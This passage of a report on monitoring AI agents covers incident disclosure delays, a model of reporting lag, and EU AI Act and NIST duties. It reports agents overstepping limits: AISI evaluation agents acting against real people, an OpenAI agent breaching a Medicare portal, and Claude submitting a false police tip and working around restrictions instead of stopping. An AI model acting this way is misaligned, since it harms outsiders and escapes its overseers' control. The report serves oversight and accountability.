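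Outside evaluators can also fail to monitor agents adequately. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access, reassessed its test designs and added monitoring while evaluations run. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October. AISI specialises in this subject but had been running dangerous tests without adequate real-time monitoring, which is a reason to check evaluators' procedures as well as developers'.

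### How long incidents took to come out

The people affected by several incidents in 2026 did not learn of them for months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

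In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers a wider group of cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

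These delays include the time a company takes to find out what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Shortening the first requires a better monitor, and shortening the second requires clearer disclosure rules or an outsider who can raise the alarm. The Philadelphia police complained about both. In the Medicare breach, the dates alone don't show how much of the three months was spent on each. Time can also pass between seeing something and understanding it, as in the Hugging Face incident.

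OpenAI publishes reports of misbehaviour by its models on a dedicated page. By 16 October it had described 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). It would be a mistake to conclude that its agents behaved better from July onwards. Recent incidents have had less time to come out, and a simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10 incidents happen every month, and half of those still unknown come to light in each three-month period. The share that has become public after t months is

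1 − 2^(−t/3)

By mid-October, about six of the 10 incidents from mid-June would be public, but only two of the 10 from mid-September. A reader of the published list would see a steep drop in incidents, even though the same number occurred in both periods.

The list also can't show how common misbehaviour is, because case reports don't include the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened. Nineteen cases would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but very few in a billion. OpenAI improved its monitors after the Hugging Face incident and searched old records again, so a burst of reports about the spring may partly reflect how thoroughly it searched that period. A competitor that has published nothing may have safer agents, weaker monitors or more legal caution about publishing.

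Published cases are much better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. One well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show which safeguard was missing. Other companies can then stage the same situation and measure how often their own agents and monitors fail.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent's category depends on what it does and whom it affects, so two agents built on the same model can face very different rules. Recruitment agents are high-risk, whereas a customer-service agent normally faces lighter rules on transparency, unless it contributes to decisions about credit or insurance. The law also treats the model and the agent built on it separately, and different companies may be responsible for each.

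Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for detecting slow drift. A company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have no records from March in October, so it could not relabel those sessions with a new judge or compare them with current behaviour. To do either, it would have to keep a fixed baseline for longer, as far as privacy law allows.

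Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. In the recruitment example, these duties give both companies a reason to exchange information, but they don't settle who should combine the confidential forms with the rankings.

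Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 normally gives the provider at most 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that knew of a serious incident and left it unreported for two months would break this rule, but the deadline would not have started if nobody had noticed the incident in that time.

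Whether an agent's learning counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned. Suppose the provider of the recruitment agent documented in its first assessment that the agent would learn how each employer likes its shortlists laid out, and set limits on that learning. The agent can then adapt within those limits without a new assessment. The provider did not plan for the agent to mark down people who had been ill, and doing so could affect compliance with the Act's requirements, so it would probably count as a substantial modification. A change in the system's intended purpose can also count. The provider has to notice a change before it can classify it.

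The duties start on different dates. Those for general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents involving the most powerful ones, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 also set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone those duties to December 2027 at the latest. A provider of a recruitment agent should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original date.

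Providers also lack detailed technical standards. European standards bodies were aiming to finish the main ones in the last quarter of 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, and drafts covering logging and human oversight could still change. The Act's requirements are fixed unless lawmakers amend them, so a company can't wait for a standard before deciding what its agents should log.

### Guidance from NIST

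In the United States, NIST's guidance on monitoring is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises organisations to plan how they will monitor a system after release, collect input from users, respond to incidents and manage changes. It also advises them to tell affected communities about incidents and errors. The framework predates today's agents and doesn't specify how many sessions to review, how sensitive a monitor should be or how quickly to report a failure, so a company could follow it and still take two months to discover an incident.
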